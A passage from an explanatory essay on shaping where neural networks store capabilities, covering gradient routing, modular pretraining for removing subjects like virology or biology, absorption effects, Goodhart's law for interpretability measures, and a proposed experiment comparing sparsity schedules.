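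In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues let the gradients for predicting the word "California" reach only one dimension of the residual stream in the middle and later layers. The words most closely aligned with that dimension afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted the gradients for those words. They could make the model write about California by raising the dimension's value.

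The researchers got less clean results when removing a capability. They routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model, then deleted those neurons.

| | Rise in loss on virology texts | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| After deletion | 1.687 | 1.939 |
| After brief retraining | 0.182 | 0.032 |

At first, the deletion hurt the model's performance on ordinary text more than on virology. A lasting difference appeared only after 32 steps of training on ordinary text and then an attempt to restore the lost knowledge with two virology texts. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reported similar problems with gradient masks that were used to confine memorised text to certain neurons. The masks made the model worse even with all its neurons in place, and removing the neurons meant to hold memorised text did more harm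 the longer the model had trained.

Newer versions have smaller drawbacks. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues block updates to the weights instead of gradients at activations, and they regularly train the model with the reserved part switched off. They used this method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given loss on other subjects, the model performed worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles. Training took about 6 per cent more compute. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model.

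In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module and tested models with up to 5 billion parameters. Switching a module off gave nearly the same result as training a separate model without that subject's data. In a test with children's stories and three seeds, the modular model's loss on the topics it was meant to keep matched that of an ordinary model after 95 per cent of its training, compared with 96 per cent for the separately trained models.

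### Why routing may have to start early

Routing often affects more examples than the ones engineers apply it to, as with "Oregon". Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. The routed examples build features in the reserved part of the network, and those features also help with related, unlabelled examples. This leaves less error to train similar features elsewhere. In the same way, the first cue in the two-cue network kept the second from developing.

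Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories. They reserved part of the network for Spanish but left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. The unlabelled stories could change any weight, but they mainly changed the reserved part.

If absorption works like this, the reserved part has to learn first. Roland and colleagues compared two training methods in models with 800 million parameters. One used routing throughout training, while the other trained a model on general data and then added a small set of new weights for each sensitive subject. When all the sensitive texts had labels, the two methods were about equally good at keeping and removing knowledge. When only some had labels, routing from the start removed the sensitive knowledge far better, probably because the unlabelled texts were mixed into the general data. With the later method, the main network had therefore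 trained on them before the new weights existed.

The new parts are not enough without routing. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained such parts without routing, then deleted them, and found that an unwanted behaviour survived.

Gradient routing gives the best evidence in this section that the path of training can determine where a network puts a capability, because the loss has no term for where the capability should go. But engineers normally keep routing until the end of training. To test whether early routing is enough, they could route for only the first fifth of training, continue normally, and then delete the part of the network reserved for the capability. If the capability still disappeared, the early routing would have fixed its location for the rest of training.

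### Optimising the measure

All these methods are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it. Training a network to score well on interpretability may move its complexity to places the score doesn't measure. SoLU made neurons easier to read but may have hidden other features, and Sheppard and colleagues' penalty produced regular neurons, many of which were near-copies. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

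Small circuits can also hide complexity. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, the strength of a single channel indicates how deeply a list is nested. Separate on-off units for one, two and three levels would need more connections, but each would have a simpler meaning. Counting connections favours the single channel, although a full explanation must also include what each strength means. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

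The researchers' best reply is a prediction about something the training did not optimise. In their account of the nesting circuit, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model, with no weights removed, made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because the explanation led to the discovery of an unknown error, it must have captured something real about the network. However, the researchers chose the three tasks they analysed by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of work.

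Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing avoids Goodhart's law because it influences the mechanism without changing what the network is rewarded for. This is convincing for behaviour, since a network can't lower its loss by appearing to keep a capability in the right place. But engineers choose the masks, and they can adjust them until a test of localisation looks good while part of the capability remains elsewhere. Trying to retrain the capability is therefore a more informative test than measuring the loss right after deletion.

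The objection also applies only partly to patterning. Wang and Murfet chose data by their effect on the LLC, but they judged the bracket networks by their answers to the excluded strings. They had already used these strings to tell which rule each of the original 30 networks followed, but no network ever trained on them. The choice of rule did change, even though one of the LLC predictions was wrong. The experiment doesn't show that the networks became any easier to understand.

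A general safeguard is to judge the result by a different measure from the one used in training. For example, researchers could give people only the explanation of a circuit, ask them to predict how the network will respond to new inputs or to the removal of a part, and compare their success across training methods.

### The same constraint with different schedules

The decisive experiment would hold the final constraint and the compute fixed and vary only the schedule. Networks with sparse weights suit this experiment because Gao and colleagues have already described how to train them and a set of tasks for measuring their circuits. One group of networks could be sparse from the first step, a second could become sparse gradually over the first half of training, and a third could stay dense until halfway and then become sparse in a single step. All three would spend the second half at the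 same sparsity, with the same data in the same order and the same learning rate.

Each group would need several seeds. Suppose the standard deviation of circuit size between seeds is 20 per cent. With ten seeds per schedule, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 9 per cent (20 × √(2/10)). A difference of 30 per cent would be clear, but one of 10 per cent could easily be chance. Detecting the small effect of the programming error would probably take far more than ten seeds per schedule.

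The schedules may also lead to different losses, and a weaker model might have smaller circuits just because it does less. The researchers would therefore have to train each group at several levels of sparsity and compare circuits at equal loss. They should also measure how much removing one task's circuit harms performance on other tasks, and how well people can predict the network's behaviour from its explanation.

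If the three groups had similar results, the constraint alone would explain the benefit, and engineers could use whichever schedule takes the least compute. If the gradual group kept smaller circuits through the second half, the schedule would have a lasting effect of its own. The researchers could then lift the constraint in all three groups and continue training. If the networks stayed easy to explain as they regained their lost ability, temporary sparsity would be far more useful than permanent sparsity.
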